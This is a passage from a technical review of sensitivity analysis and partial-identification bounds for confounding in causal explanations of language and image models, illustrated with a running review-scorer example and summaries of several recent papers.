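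Suppose the unadjusted effect of good food is too high by 1.2. Adjusting for service alone leaves a bias of 0.2, adjusting for ambiance alone leaves 0.8, and adjusting for both leaves none. Service removes 1.0 if the analyst adjusts for it first and 0.8 if the analyst adjusts for it second, so its share of the bias is the average, 0.9. Ambiance removes 0.4 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, so its share is 0.3.

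In a simulation with 17 variables, the five true confounders had the five highest values across ten runs. In data from a randomised HIV trial, where nothing should confound the treatment, all the values were close to zero. When the researchers made the treatment and outcome depend on some of the patients' characteristics, the method found those characteristics. In a study of heart catheters in intensive care, it ranked a score for the severity of illness among the main confounders and gave the patient's ID number a value of almost zero.

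The method cannot detect a hidden confounder, because it assumes that adjusting for all the recorded variables gives the true effect. It also splits credit between similar variables. If the only recorded variables were two identical copies of the service label, each would get 0.5, half of the 1.0 that adjusting for service removes, and either copy alone would be too weak a benchmark. Contributions can also cancel, as Brockschmidt and colleagues point out, so a variable with a value of zero is not necessarily harmless.

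### Isolated effects of language

Concept labels leave out most of a text. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2025) divides a text into the attribute under study and everything else. The isolated effect is the average change in the outcome when the attribute changes and everything else keeps the same distribution. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *TEXT-TRANSPORT* (2023), estimated natural effects, which also include the influence of whatever usually accompanies the attribute. For the review scorer, the natural effect of good food is 2.2 and the isolated effect is 1.

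The outcome in their framework is a reader's response, such as how helpful people find a product review. If researchers assign texts to readers at random, all the confounding comes from other properties of the text. The same is true when the outcome is the output of a model that takes only the text as input, so researchers could also use the framework to explain that model's outputs. The estimate takes four steps.

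1. Represent the rest of the text as a list of numbers, for example with a language model.
2. Train a model to predict the outcome from the attribute and these numbers.
3. Train a second model to predict from the numbers alone whether the text has the attribute. Weight each text by one divided by the predicted probability of the attribute value it actually has, with a minus sign for texts without the attribute.
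4. Use the first model to predict the outcome of every text with and without the attribute, and average the differences. Then correct this average with the first model's weighted prediction errors.

The estimate is correct on average if either model is correct. But both models use the same representation, and if it omits a confounder, both can be wrong. Building on *Long Story Short*, Lin and colleagues limit the resulting bias to

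$$|\text{bias}| \le \sigma\,\nu\, C_Y\, C_D$$

σ² (fidelity) is the first model's mean squared prediction error, and ν² (overlap) is the average squared weight. Smaller values are better for both. The analyst chooses $C_Y$ and $C_D$ to express how much the omitted information would add to the outcome model and to the weights, respectively.

Improving one measure can worsen the other. If the representation of a review contains nothing useful, σ² is 0.64 for the review scorer and ν² is 4. If it contains information about service, σ² falls to 0 because the model can predict every score exactly, but ν² rises to 6.25 because reviews with good food and bad service are rare and get large weights. If food and service agreed in 99% of reviews, ν² would be about 101, and a few unusual reviews would dominate the correction in the last step.

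Lin and colleagues also use the term "robustness value", but for a different quantity, |estimate|/(σν), which is the value of $C_Y C_D$ at which the estimate could be zero. For the review scorer without service, it is 2.2/1.6 = 1.375, while Cinelli and Hazlett's robustness value is 72%. Lin and colleagues' value is not a percentage, so the two can't be used interchangeably.

In their first experiment, the researchers used ten categories of words, such as internet slang, to generate artificial "helpful" votes for Amazon reviews. They estimated the effect of one category at a time, using two to nine of the others to represent the rest of the text. As they added categories, the estimates came closer to the true effect, σ² fell, ν² rose, and the robustness value increased. The test shows that the measures can track a bias of known origin. All nine categories together contained every confounder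 by construction, but an analyst of real text could never guarantee this.

The second experiment used Reddit posts by people taking one of two weight-loss drugs, tirzepatide or semaglutide. The outcome was whether they had lost more than 5% of their body weight. A clinical trial supplied the reference effect. Lin and colleagues tried eleven representations of the posts. All the 95% confidence intervals included the trial's result, but they also included zero. One representation had a much larger ν² than the others. Several had negative estimates of ν², which the researchers attribute to noise, since an average of squares can't be negative.

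They looked more closely at one of the two representations with the highest robustness values. Removing any of four relevant word categories, or masking drug names, body weights and words such as "gain" and "loss", did not add enough potential bias to change the estimate's sign. They conclude that the estimate is robust but noisy. This is a modest result because the confidence interval included zero before any allowance for confounding. The estimate also concerns the drug's effect on patients rather than an effect of language. Illness or income could influence both the choice of drug and the weight loss without appearing in the post, and masking words cannot show how much these factors matter.

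### Bounds without assumptions

An analyst who is unwilling to guess the confounder's strength can calculate the full range of effects that the data allow. The economist Charles Manski published such bounds in 1990. Suppose the output lies between 0 and 1, a share p of the texts have the concept, and the average output is $m_1$ for those texts and $m_0$ for the others. We know what the model returns for the texts that have the concept. For the others, the output with the concept added could be anything from 0 to 1, so

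$$p\,m_1 \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(C=1)] \;\le\; p\,m_1 + (1-p)$$

$$(1-p)\,m_0 \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(C=0)] \;\le\; (1-p)\,m_0 + p$$

The first range has width 1 − p and the second has width p, so the range for the effect always has width 1. This range always includes zero, because the data never contain the same text both with and without the concept, so every text might have received the same output either way.

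The review scorer's outputs run from 0 to 3, so the range of possible effects is three times as wide, from −0.4 to 2.6. If the analyst assumes that good food never lowers a score, the lower limit rises to 0. If confounding can only have inflated the simple comparison, the upper limit falls to 2.2.

McClean and colleagues narrow the range by assuming that hidden confounding is at most some multiple of the recorded confounding. Suppose adjusting for ambiance lowers the estimated effect of food from 2.2 to 1.9, a change of 0.3. If the hidden confounders shift the estimate by at most twice as much, the effect lies between 1.3 and 2.5. This range excludes the true effect of 1, because omitting service shifts the estimate by 0.9, three times as much as adjusting for ambiance does. They also account for the uncertainty in measuring the recorded confounding, which can make a result look either more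 or less robust.

### Image generators that disagree about an intervention

Confounding can also affect the tools researchers use to edit inputs. An image generator trained on photographs in which young people often wear make-up may add make-up whenever it makes a face younger. In *A Causal Bootstrap for Diverse Image Generation Under Unobserved Confounding*, Chen, Ruan and Zhang (2026) train several generators that fit the same images but make different predictions about an intervention.

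Chen and colleagues' generator represents the hidden confounder as the cluster each image belongs to. Training includes a reward, weighted by γ, for the generator's uncertainty about the cluster. They prove that, under certain conditions, a small γ changes the predicted results of an intervention in proportion to γ, while the training loss grows only with γ². A small γ can therefore change these predictions noticeably with very little loss of fit.

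One test used handwritten zeros and ones on green or blue backgrounds, with a hidden variable that influenced both digit and colour. The table gives the probability of a blue background after setting the digit. The last column is the difference between the two probabilities.

| | Digit set to 0 | Digit set to 1 | Effect of the digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Bounds without assumptions | 0.28 to 0.82 | 0.42 to 0.88 | −0.40 to 0.60 |
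| γ = 0 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| γ = 1 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.02 |
| γ = 10 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| γ = 100 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.11 |

Retraining the same kind of generator from a new random start would not have revealed this uncertainty. An earlier method gave nearly the same predictions in all five runs, even though the bounds allowed a much wider range.

The generators still cover only part of that range. Their predicted effects lie between 0.02 and 0.11, so an analyst who treated this spread as the full uncertainty would have excluded the true effect of 0.20. The same happened with celebrity photographs, where the true effect of being young on heavy make-up was 0.13 and the four settings gave effects between −0.06 and 0.02. Chen and colleagues state that their method does not guarantee full coverage. In the digit test, the error in the joint probabilities of digit and colour ranged from 0.007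 to 0.052 across the settings, so some of the disagreement may come from generators that fit less well.

Large differences between such generators would be a reason not to rely on the edits of any one of them, but agreement would be weak evidence that the edits are correct.

### When to query the model instead

Bounds are wide because they treat the output for an altered text as unknown. An analyst who can run the model and make a good edit can measure that output. If outputs lie between 0 and 1, each edit raises or lowers the output by at most 1, so 100 randomly chosen texts give a 95% interval for the average change no wider than about 0.4. Without assumptions, even a million unedited texts leave a range of width 1.

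Imperfect edits can still be better than bounds. If at most 5% of the edits contain an off-target change that affects the output, these changes cannot bias the average effect by more than 0.05. People can estimate that share by checking a sample of edits, although they may miss changes the model is sensitive to. An analyst who has only labels and stored outputs cannot check a missing concept this way.

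Sensitivity analysis and bounds are more useful when the analyst cannot intervene. An outside auditor, for example, may have only a log of past decisions. Researchers also cannot intervene when an experiment on real outcomes would be unethical, or when they want to study the effect of training data but retraining is too expensive.

Sensitivity analyses are rare. Cinelli and Hazlett cite a count of papers published in 2017 in three leading political science journals. Of the 64 that clearly described a strategy for identifying a causal effect without a randomised experiment, only four included a formal sensitivity analysis. There seems to be no comparable count for explanation research, but sensitivity analysis does not appear to be standard practice there either. None of the ten interpretability papers that Lin and Liu audited had a section on identification assumptions, and Elazar and colleagues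 did not measure how much confounders might have influenced their results, leaving that for future work. Readers can calculate the robustness value themselves when a paper reports a linear regression's t-statistic and degrees of freedom.
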